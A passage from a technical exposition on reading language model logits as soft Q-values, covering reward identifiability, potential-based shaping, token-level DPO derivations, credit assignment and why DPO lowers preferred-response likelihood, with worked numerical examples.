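To prove the second claim, set $\beta$ and the sampling temperature $\tau$ to 1 for now and treat the logits as Q-values. The task is to find a reward that makes them optimal. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the only candidate:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s').$$

The right-hand side depends only on the logits, because $V(s')$ is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values at $s'$, or zero if the response has ended. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues prove that this formula gives a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and optimal soft Q-functions.

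First, every set of Q-values is optimal for some reward. The formula defines that reward so that the Q-values satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Solving the equation backwards from the last token, as in the tree, gives only one answer at each step, so these Q-values must be the optimal ones.

Second, two different rewards never share a Q-function. Working backwards from the ends of the responses, we reach a first token where the rewards differ. They agree on everything after this token, so $V(s')$ is the same for both, and the Q-values $r(s,a)+V(s')$ must differ.

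The proof has three premises:

- The text never returns to an earlier state, and every response eventually ends. Appending tokens guarantees the first part and a length limit the second. Rafailov and colleagues note that their proof fails in general MDPs, where an agent can come back to a state it has left.
- Each token leads to exactly one next text, so there is a single $V(s')$ to subtract.
- Finished responses have a value of zero. Otherwise part of the reward could sit in the terminal value, and the formula would miss it.

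A limited context window doesn't violate the first premise. A model that reads only the last few thousand tokens may receive the same window twice, but the full text is longer the second time. The full text can still be the state, because a policy can ignore part of its state.

An even shorter proof works for any policy that gives every token a positive probability. Let the reward for each token be $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and suppose every state has a soft value of zero. Then $Q(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and the soft value of each state is $\beta\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\beta\log 1=0$, which is consistent with the assumption. So a model that picks tokens uniformly at random, one that repeats the word "the" 99.9 per cent of the time, and one that writes correct proofs are each optimal for the reward defined by their own probabilities.

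### The state-dependent offset

With $\beta$ and $\tau$ restored, the model samples in proportion to $\exp(z/\tau)$ and the soft-optimal policy in proportion to $\exp(Q/\beta)$. The two agree exactly when their exponents differ by a constant within each state, which gives

$$z(s,a) = \frac{\tau}{\beta}\,Q(s,a) + C(s).$$

Recovering Q-values from logits therefore requires $\beta$ and a value of $C(s)$ for every state, and the model's probabilities don't determine either. Rafailov and colleagues sample at temperature $\beta$ and set $C(s)=0$. This choice of $C(s)$ is a legitimate convention, but it also determines which reward the logits correspond to.

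The tree with four responses shows how much the convention matters. Its soft Q-values at $\beta=1$ are 2.127 and 1.693 for A and B as first tokens, 2 and 0 after A, and 1 and 1 after B. If a model has these values as its logits at $\tau=1$, adding 5 to both logits after A changes them to 7 and 5 but leaves their probabilities at 0.881 and 0.119. However, $V(A)$ becomes $\log(e^7+e^5)=7.127$. The first token A still has a logit of 2.127, so its reward becomes $2.127-7.127=-5$.

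The table compares the original reward, the reward after this shift, and the reward from the short proof, in which every state has value zero.

| | Original | After adding 5 | Every state worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A as first token | 0 | −5 | −0.500 |
| Reward for B as first token | 0 | 0 | −0.933 |
| Reward for A after A | 2 | 7 | −0.127 |
| Reward for B after A | 0 | 5 | −2.127 |
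| Reward for either token after B | 1 | 1 | −0.693 |
| V(A) | 2.127 | 7.127 | 0 |
| Total for AA | 2 | 2 | −0.627 |
| Total for AB | 0 | 0 | −2.627 |
| Total for BA or BB | 1 | 1 | −1.627 |

All three rewards have the same soft-optimal policy. In the first column, the agent picks A because of the reward it can get afterwards. In the last column, looking ahead gains it nothing because every text has the same value. The policy is equally consistent with both explanations.

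These changes of reward are examples of potential-based shaping, which adds $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Adding 5 to both Q-values after A corresponds to setting $\Phi(A)=-5$ and $\Phi=0$ everywhere else. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies of ordinary reinforcement learning. It also preserves soft-optimal policies, because the intermediate potentials cancel along a response, just as soft values do, leaving only the potentials at the two ends in the total. The potential at the end must be zero, because a potential of 3 on the finished response AA would raise its reward from 2 to 5 and change the policy. A potential at the prompt changes every response's total by the same amount, as in the last column, so it doesn't affect the comparisons between responses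 that DPO learns from.

Training usually leaves the offset undetermined. If a loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, adding the same constant to every logit in a state doesn't change the loss. For the SFT loss, the derivative with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 for the token in the demonstration, so these derivatives sum to zero over the vocabulary. A trained network still has a particular offset in each state, but these offsets come from its initial weights, its architecture and the parameters that different states share. Whether they still track value has to be measured.

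Some losses do depend on the offset. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add the term $-\log\sum_a\exp z(s,a)$ to the SFT loss to raise the value of states in the demonstrations. Adding 1 to every logit in such a state lowers this term by 1 without changing any probabilities, so the combined loss has no minimum if the logits are unrestricted. Their goal is to improve beam search, which keeps several candidate responses at each step and ranks them by log-probability. The offset doesn't affect log-probabilities, but a gradient step on the new term also sharpens the distribution, because it raises each logit in proportion to its token's probability. Any gain in beam search must come from such changes to the distribution, not from the higher values themselves.

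Other researchers get the missing values from outside the policy. In *Direct Value Optimization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) restate the theorem that a language model is an optimal soft Q-function under some reward. For training, they write $Q$ as $\beta\log\pi+V$ and estimate $V$ by tree search or with a separately trained value model.

The entropy weight $\beta$, like the offset, cannot be recovered from the probabilities, because doubling $\beta$ and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged. Lowering the sampling temperature also has a different effect from lowering $\beta$. At $\tau=0.5$, the tree's original logits give A a probability of 0.704 as the first token, while the soft-optimal policy for the same reward at $\beta=0.5$ gives it 0.790. The probabilities differ because the original logits include entropy bonuses calculated at $\beta=1$, which are too large for $\beta=0.5$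 and favor B, since it leaves two equally good continuations open.

### Logits, advantages, log-ratios and rewards

Papers on fine-tuning use several token-level scores that are easy to confuse. The table gives each score for the first token A, using the original logits with $\beta=\tau=1$ and a reference model that picks tokens at random.

| Quantity | Formula | First token A | Effect of adding $k$ to every logit in state $s$ |
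|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $z(s,a)$ | 2.127 | Rises by $k$ |
| Log-probability | $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ | −0.500 | None |
| Soft advantage | $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ | −0.500 | None |
| Log-ratio | $\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$ | 0.194 | None |
| Reward | $Q(s,a)-V(s')$ | 0 | Rises by $k$ for tokens chosen in $s$, falls by $k$ for the token that led to $s$ |

Subtracting the current state's value from the soft Q-value gives the soft advantage, and subtracting the next state's value gives the reward. If the policy is optimal for that reward, the soft advantage equals $\beta$ times the log-probability. This equality does not hold for other rewards, although the log-probability can still be computed.

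The log-ratio is the implicit reward of DPO. In the version of the theory that keeps the reference model outside the Q-function, it equals $r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$ for the optimal policy, so a single token's log-ratio is a shaped reward. The first token A has zero reward but a positive log-ratio, because the text after it has a higher value than the prompt. Over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel and the log-ratios add up to the total reward minus $V(x)$. A log-ratio is therefore easier to interpret for a complete response than for a single token.

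### What a policy reveals about its reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what an observer could infer about an agent's reward from perfect knowledge of its soft-optimal policy. For any policy with positive probabilities, the observer can choose a value $v(s)$ for every state freely, and exactly one reward then fits both the policy and the chosen values:

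$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

They prove this for discounted problems with no end, and show that the same freedom remains in finite ones, except that the terminal values are fixed. Counting unknowns in the tree gives the same answer. Its three states have two tokens each, so the reward consists of six numbers. The policy supplies only three independent probabilities, because the two in each state sum to 1. The three missing numbers are the values of the prompt, A and B.

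An ordinary optimal policy reveals much less about the reward than an entropy-regularised one. An observer who sees an agent always answer AA learns only that no other response has a higher reward. Raising the reward for AA from 2 to 100 would not change this agent's behavior, but under entropy regularisation it would make AA far more likely. If $\beta$ is known, the entropy-regularised policy therefore determines the reward up to shaping. For text, this means that the policy determines the difference in total reward between any two responses to the same prompt, which is $\beta$ times the difference in their log-probabilities, but not how each response's total is divided among its tokens.

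*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and identifies another source of ambiguity. Rewards can take any value in situations the policy reaches with probability zero. A softmax gives every token some probability, so for a language model the only such situations are responses to prompts that never occur.

How reward is divided among tokens matters for predicting an agent's behavior under new conditions, which is how Cao and colleagues motivate their work. Two agents with the rewards in the first two columns of the earlier table behave identically without discounting. If both re-optimise with a discount factor of 0.5, the first picks A as its first token 55 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. If responses must stop after one token, the figures are 50 per cent and 0.7 per cent. An observer who interpreted the −5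 in the shifted logits as a dislike of A would be right about the second agent but badly wrong about the first.

An observer can also use such differences to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if the observer sees optimal policies for the same reward under two discount factors or two transition rules, and the settings differ enough, only a constant remains unknown. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if one potential in the first setting and another in the second turn the reward into the same shaped reward. For undiscounted text, the transition rule is always to append the token, so the same potential works in both settings and identification fails. Training a second model on the same reward with a different $\beta$ doesn't help either, because its policy also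 depends only on the totals of whole responses. Changing the discount factor can help only if someone trains the model again under the new one.

### Next-token scores and the future

The same mathematics is relevant to whether a model that predicts one token at a time can plan ahead. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual autoregressive models, which score one next token at a time, with energy-based models, which apply a softmax to the scores of complete responses. In an energy-based model, the end of a response affects how its beginning is scored, but normalising the model takes too much computation.

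Blondel and colleagues start from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a response into next-token probabilities, and derive the soft Bellman equation, with next-token scores in place of soft Q-values. The computation needed to convert those scores into rewards grows in proportion to the length of the response, while the computation needed to convert rewards into scores grows exponentially with length.

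They also prove that the two kinds of model reach the same minimum loss when learning from demonstrations, provided that each can represent any function. To check this, they trained tiny models on synthetic data, with vocabularies and sequences small enough to compute the normalising constant exactly. The losses converged to the same minimum and stayed close throughout training.

In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that training language models to predict each token from the correct preceding text is myopic and leads to planning failures. Blondel and colleagues use this result to reply that the best possible next-token predictor already accounts for the future, so the failures must come from the difficulty of reaching that optimum.

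The reply is correct about the objective, but "accounting for the future" is a weak property here. Suppose a model learns from responses that the tree's soft-optimal policy produced. It should start with A 60.7 per cent of the time, because that is the combined share of AA and AB in the data. A program could get this number by counting first tokens, without using the second tokens. The count reflects the future only because the policy that produced the data already accounted for it. On a prompt with no close match in the data, there is nothing to count, and the model has to estimate from the preceding text alone how the possible continuations compare. Blondel and colleagues list this double task of scoring the next token and summing over all futures among the limitations of their result. The result doesn't cover the errors that real networks and training introduce.

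### Truncated sampling

Many systems don't sample from the full softmax. They drop unlikely tokens, for example all but the 50 most probable, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Cao and colleagues observe that a soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. A truncated policy is therefore not soft-optimal for any finite reward over the full vocabulary. It can be soft-optimal if the dropped tokens get a reward of minus infinity. Blondel and colleagues similarly give every token except the end-of-sequence token a score of minus infinity at the length limit.

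The repair also changes the implied rewards of responses that truncation leaves in place. In the tree, dropping tokens with a probability below 0.2 removes B after A. The first token is still A with probability 0.607, but AA now always follows. With the reward for BA held at 1, the implied reward for AA rises from 2 to 2.127. A policy that was optimal for the original grader, with AB forbidden, would start with A only 57.6 per cent of the time, because its first-token probabilities would account for the loss of AB. Truncation acts on each token separately, so it doesn't adjust the probabilities of earlier tokens.

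### Training that stops early

A model whose training stops before the optimum is still optimal for some reward, but not for the one its trainers used. Suppose that training on the tree begins with random choices and stops when the model chooses A as the first token with probability 0.55 and, after A, chooses A again with probability 0.7. After B, it still chooses each token with probability 0.5. The sum of reward and entropy has then risen about 70 per cent of the way from its value under random choice to its optimum, and is only 0.07 short.

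The implied rewards are much further off. With BA fixed at 1, they are 1.54 for AA and 0.69 for AB, where the grader gave 2 and 0. The error is largest for AB because the grader's reward makes that response rare. Changing the probability of a rare response barely affects the average score but can change the log-probability a lot. Rewards inferred from log-probabilities are therefore least reliable for the responses that training was meant to suppress.

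Blondel and colleagues prove that if every next-token score is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct soft Q-value, the KL divergence between the model's distribution over responses and the optimal one is at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the maximum response length. For 1,000 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 20, so the two distributions could still be very different. This is a worst-case bound, and errors in a real model may partly cancel.

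### Tool outputs and user turns

When a model calls a search engine or waits for a user's reply, the next text no longer depends only on the model's own tokens. The soft Bellman equation then averages over the possible next states, and the log-probability of each action becomes

$$\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

Summing along an episode that starts at $s_0$ and ends in a state worth zero, the values no longer cancel completely:

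$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + \sum_t \beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t) + \sum_t\big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\big).$$

Each term in the last sum measures luck, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected when the model acted. These terms are all zero if transitions are deterministic. If transitions are random, the terms average to zero over many episodes, but not within any particular episode.

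For example, suppose a model can either answer at once, for a reward of 1, or search first. Half the time, the search finds a useful page, after which a right answer earns 2 and a wrong one earns 0. Otherwise it finds nothing, and both possible answers earn 0. At $\beta=1$, the two search outcomes have soft values of 2.127 and 0.693, which average 1.410. The soft value at the start is $\log(e^{1.410}+e^{1})=1.919$.

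| Episode | True reward | $V(s_0)$ plus log-probabilities | Luck term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, useful page, right answer | 2 | 1.283 | 0.717 |
| Search, nothing found, either answer | 0 | 0.717 | −0.717 |

The true rewards differ by 2, but the difference computed from the log-probabilities is only 0.566. The model made the same decision to search in both episodes, so its probability for that decision doesn't depend on which search succeeded. A method that replaces rewards with log-probabilities will therefore get the reward difference between such episodes wrong, unless it also has an estimate of $V$ to calculate the luck terms.

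### When any reward will do

A defender of the second claim can reply that none of these cases is a counterexample. The truncated policy is optimal for a reward with some entries equal to minus infinity, and the half-trained model is optimal for a reward of 1.54 for AA and 0.69 for AB. The formula Cao and colleagues prove already averages over next states, so it also covers search engines and users.

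The reply is right, but the reward is computed from the model's own probabilities, so calling the model optimal for it adds no information beyond those probabilities. That description can't explain the model's behavior. It also can't show that training succeeded, because a model from a failed run would be optimal for a reward computed in the same way, just as a chess player who loses every game is optimal for a reward that favors losing.

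Testing the third claim requires a reward specified without looking at the model's probabilities. If the tree's grader is known to give AA, BA and AB rewards of 2, 1 and 0, then under a soft-optimal policy the log-probability of AA must exceed that of BA by $1/\beta$, and BA's must exceed AB's by the same amount. In the half-trained model these gaps are 0.54 and 0.31, which would require $\beta$ to be about 1.9 and about 3.2 respectively. The logits are therefore not soft Q-values for this grader at any entropy weight $\beta$.

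## Direct preference optimization as learning a soft Q-function

The grader's scores in the last test were known in advance, but trainers usually have only judgements about which of two responses is better. DPO adjusts a model's probabilities to fit those judgements. If it succeeds completely, the model's logits are soft Q-values, up to the usual offset, for a reward that explains the judges' preferences. Rafailov and colleagues first derived the method for whole responses in 2023, and a partly different team derived the same loss at the token level in 2024.

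### The derivation for whole responses

For a reward $r(x,y)$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty is, as before,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

Going from reward to policy this way requires a sum over every possible response. The 2023 paper goes in the other direction and solves for the reward:

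$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels when both responses answer the same prompt:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

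Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the recorded judgements gives the DPO loss.

The tree with four responses gives a numerical example of the cancellation. If the reference model picks every token at random and $\beta=1$, then $Z=3.456$ and $\log Z=1.240$.

| Response | Reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
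| AA | 2 | 0.534 | 0.760 | 2 |
| AB | 0 | 0.072 | −1.240 | 0 |
| BA | 1 | 0.197 | −0.240 | 1 |
| BB | 1 | 0.197 | −0.240 | 1 |

The log-ratios of AA and BA differ by 1, as their rewards do, so both columns give a 73 per cent chance that a judge will prefer AA to BA.

Replacing scores with log-ratios doesn't restrict the rewards that DPO can learn. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt give the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of such rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the one with $Z(x)=1$. In the table, this reward is the original reward minus 1.240.

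The derivation assumes that the data are sufficient to estimate how often judges prefer one response to another, but a typical dataset has only one judgement for each pair. If AA beats BA in the only recorded comparison, the loss keeps falling as AA's log-ratio rises relative to BA's, and no finite reward difference minimises it. Training has to stop at some finite gap, and the result depends on where it stops.

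DPO nevertheless did well against PPO in the 2023 experiments. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. That version of PPO was trained to maximise the true reward under the same penalty, so it can't have reached the optimum if DPO scored higher. On the Reddit TL;DR task of summarising forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO.

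### The derivation token by token

The 2024 derivation starts from the soft Bellman equation, with the reference model folded into the reward:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) + V(s_{t+1}).$$

Solving for the reward and adding up over a response of $T$ tokens gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big].$$

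The value subtracted at one step belongs to the state where the next step begins. Moving each value along by one step pairs $Q(s_t,a_t)$ with $V(s_t)$. This leaves $V(s_0)$ unpaired at the start, and at the end $V(s_T)$, which is zero because the response has finished:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

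For the optimal policy, $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$ equals $\beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)$, so

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The last step is to substitute this into the token-level Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V(s_0)$ cancels, leaving the difference between two sums of token log-ratios. Each sum equals the log-ratio of the whole response, so this is the 2023 DPO loss, and $V(s_0)$ is the same quantity as $\beta\log Z(x)$ in that loss's derivation.

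Training therefore doesn't change. The first derivation used only the sum of the token log-ratios, while the new one also gives each term a meaning. At the optimum, a token's log-ratio equals $r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$, its advantage under the KL penalty. For AA the two tokens contribute 0.194 and 0.566, which add up to the 0.760 in the table. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) derives the same structure in the opposite direction, starting from the optimal distribution over whole responses, placing the entire reward on the last token and working backwards to a Q-value for each earlier token.

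The algebra requires $V(s_T)=0$, so it doesn't apply to a response that the dataset cuts off midway, because the value of the unfinished text stays in the sum. It also requires deterministic transitions. Plain DPO leaves out the luck terms from the search-engine example, so it would credit an agent's tokens with reward that came from a lucky search result. This is a problem for Rafailov and colleagues' suggestion, made for future work, that DPO on full transcripts could teach web-browsing agents to explore optimally.

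### A token-level derivation with a different result

A token-level derivation need not lead back to DPO. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, use the ordinary Q-function of the reference model, meaning the average reward if the reference model writes the rest of the response. In each state, their policy maximises the average advantage of the next token minus a KL penalty, and the solution is

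$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)/\beta)}{Z(s)}.$$

Every state now has its own $Z(s)$. Two responses pass through different states, so these normalisers don't cancel as $Z(x)$ did. Averaging over the reference model's tokens turns each of them into a KL divergence, and the preference formula becomes $P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(u-\delta)$. Here $u$ is DPO's difference in log-ratios, and

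$$\delta = \beta\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\ \text{along } y_2 \;-\; \beta\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\ \text{along } y_1.$$

In the tree, a random reference model gets an average reward of 1 after either first token. The new policy therefore picks A and B equally often at the start and produces AA with probability 0.440, compared with 0.534 under the soft-optimal policy. The log-ratios of AA and BA differ by only 0.566. Adding the KL term for the state after A, which is 0.434, gives the true difference of 1.

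Both derivations are sound, but a soft Q-value assumes that the improved policy will write the rest of the response, while $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ assumes that the old policy will. Zeng, Liu and colleagues report that their loss balances quality and diversity better than DPO does on film reviews and single-turn dialogue. *TokenRatio* (2026) builds on their objective, arguing that training should aim to improve decisions in each state and not merely spread a whole-response signal over the tokens.

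### What comparisons leave undetermined

The 2024 paper extends the earlier result about representable rewards to tokens. It treats two token-level rewards as equivalent if potential-based shaping turns one into the other. Its theorem states that, for any reference model and any $\beta>0$, every class of rewards consistent with the preference model contains a reward of the form

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s),$$

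provided that finished responses have zero value. The proof rests on the fact that the optimal policy's log-ratio is the original reward after shaping with the potential $V$, which changes neither the optimal policy nor the preferences.

DPO can thus fit the preferences of either a grader who scores every token or one who scores only finished responses. If both graders give each response the same total score, their preferences and the optimal model are the same. As with any soft-optimal policy, the preferences can determine each token's advantage but not how a response's reward is divided among its tokens.

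Even the advantages are determined only if the data fix the probability of every response. Suppose the dataset compares only AA with BA, and judges choose AA 73.1 per cent of the time. The loss is minimised when the log-ratio of AA exceeds that of BA by 1. A model can achieve this by starting with A 73.1 per cent of the time and picking the second token at random. Or it can pick the first token at random, then choose A with probability 0.731 after A and 0.269 after B. Both models give AA a probability of 0.366 and BA a probability of 0.134, so both minimise the loss. But all the credit goes to the first token in the first model and to the second token in the second. The models also give different probabilities to AB, which no judge saw, with 0.366 in the first and 0.134 in the second.

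Real datasets are far sparser than this, so how a trained network spreads credit over tokens depends on its architecture, its initial weights and what it learned from other examples, and the theorem doesn't determine it. Some later work overlooks this. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, infers that any preference-trained model already encodes token-level credit, perhaps as a "free" byproduct of alignment training. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) substitutes a trained DPO model for the optimal policy because the two training objectives share an optimum, then uses the model's log-ratios as advantages for teaching smaller models. But a particular training run may not have reached that optimum.

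### Credit assignment on edited summaries

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a trained model spreads credit sensibly across tokens, using TL;DR, the open model Pythia 2.8B and the default settings of the public DPO code. In their main example, a Reddit user had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars, received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job and wondered whether to negotiate. They took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. They then coloured each token by its log-ratio between the DPO model and the SFT model. The wrong salary and job level stood out with low values, while the other tokens kept roughly the values they had in the correct summary.

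This is the pattern one would hope for, since training used only judgements of whole summaries. The second error also stood out although it came after the first, so the model hadn't just given low scores to everything after a mistake. An appendix has two similar cases, with an invented "busted knee" and "iPhone". But these are only a few examples, and the paper gives no error rate and calls for a larger study.

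Later checks are less encouraging, though most come from papers that propose a competing method. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO assigned nearly uniform rewards to the tokens in one example pair of responses. It gave lower rewards to some wrong tokens, such as an incorrect "13", but its rewards did not reflect subtler differences. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) argues that DPO needs a lot of data to learn token rewards, which is a problem for code because few training sets include test cases. It also finds that correct tokens in the closing part of a program can get negative rewards when the loss includes that part.

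*Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token-level implicit rewards through a training run. The ranking of tokens by the size of their reward grew closer to the final ranking over time, but the top 20 per cent of tokens still overlapped only partly with the final top 20 per cent. If these rewards were reliable advantages for a fixed judge, we would expect the set of most important tokens to settle early. The changes don't prove that the final set is wrong, but they mean that which tokens rank as most important depends on when training stops.

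Localised log-ratios can also appear without any preference training. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared the same instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B under two prompts, one with a fact about the user, such as a preference for mornings, and one with that field empty. The differences in log-probability concentrated on the tokens related to the fact. This is useful for the paper's goal of finding statements that suit several people. But it makes a spike on the relevant words weak evidence for a learned Q-function, because comparing two models given different information about a topic can produce the same spike.

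Papers disagree about what a high log-ratio means. In the 2024 theory, it marks a token that improves the response, wherever it occurs. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) treats high values in rejected responses as a risk score, a sign that the model has become too confident in poor text. A rejected response can contain good sentences, so a high value there could mean either, and the log-ratio alone doesn't show which.

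### Beam search as value-guided search

Some systems improve their output by searching over several continuations, with a separately trained value model to judge unfinished text. At the optimum, DPO makes the extra model unnecessary. Suppose a search looks $K+1$ tokens ahead and adds up the rewards, the reference terms and the value of the state it reaches. The same cancellation as before gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big] + V(s_{K+1}) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{K}\beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t).$$

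All candidates share the same prompt, so they have the same $V(s_0)$, and ranking them by this score is the same as ranking them by log-probability, as beam search already does. A complete search would return the response with the highest $R(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is not always the one with the highest reward.

The right-hand side contains $\pi^*$, the optimum for the reward on the left. If a trained model has not reached this optimum, the equation holds for it only with a different reward on the left. Suppose a model for the tree starts with A 55 per cent of the time. After A it picks at random, and after B it chooses A 70 per cent of the time. BA has a probability of 0.315 and AA only 0.275, so likelihood search returns BA, for a reward of 1. A search with the grader's rewards and values would return AA, for a reward of 2. Every model is soft-optimal for some reward,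 but BA scores highest under the reward for which this model is optimal.

Rafailov and colleagues tried this on 256 held-out TL;DR prompts, with DPO models trained at three values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared each model's summary with the one people had preferred in the dataset. Keeping five candidates at each step raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent over keeping one, which they describe as comparable to published gains from search with a trained value function. If these are percentage points, chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gain, because with 256 prompts the difference between two independent win rates near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points.

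With more than five candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, despite GPT-4's known preference for long answers. The paper attributes this to over-optimisation, where a harder search finds responses that the learned reward overrates. If so, the model had not reached the optimum for the judges' reward, because a better search wouldn't be expected to make summaries so much worse if the score were correct. The gain at five candidates could also simply mean that picking one token at a time misses good sentences and a modest search recovers them. Running the same search on the SFT model would help separate the two explanations.

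### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO training often lowers the probability of preferred responses, though it lowers that of rejected responses faster. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two. In the 2024 experiments, the implicit rewards of both kinds of response declined when SFT came before DPO. Without SFT, the rewards showed little trend, and those of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

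Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a short calculation. Averaging the log-ratio over tokens drawn from the reference model gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right] = -\beta\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} = -\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

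The divergence is zero when training begins and positive once the model differs from the reference, so the average log-ratio has to fall. This average is over responses sampled from the reference model, and the log-ratios of individual responses can still rise. In the tree, the four log-ratios average −0.240 at the optimum, but the log-ratio of AA is 0.760.

The paper connects this average to preferred responses by noting that the reference model is commonly made by SFT on preferred responses alone. If the reference matched their distribution exactly, the average would be over preferred responses, and they would have to become less likely on average. No real reference matches it exactly. It might give the one recorded preferred response to a prompt a probability of 0.001, and DPO could raise this to 0.01 while making other likely responses less likely. *MaPPO* (2025) overstates the result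 by calling it a proof that DPO "inevitably lowers" the likelihood of the chosen response. *DPO-Shift* (2025) did find that the average likelihood of preferred responses fell on both training and test data, which fits the calculation but could have other causes.

The formula also doesn't depend on Q-functions or even on preferences. Adding random noise to a model's weights would lower the same average, so the decline isn't evidence that DPO has learned a soft Q-function. The calculation doesn't show which responses gain the lost probability.

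Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the lost probability to how a softmax responds when training pushes down an unlikely token. A step against the rejected token raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Take four tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and push down the last one with a step of size 1. The new probabilities are 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. The top token gained 0.10, nearly all of it from the two middle tokens, which the loss didn't target. They call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely and the distribution already has a sharp peak, which SFT tends to create.

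Ren and Sutherland checked this on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. During DPO, the preferred responses, the rejected ones and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. The model's own top choice at each position of the preferred response became more likely, and the total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. To fix this, they included the rejected responses in SFT so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely text. This made the model slightly worse before DPO, but after four epochs of DPO its responses beat the baseline's 69 per cent of the time with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude.

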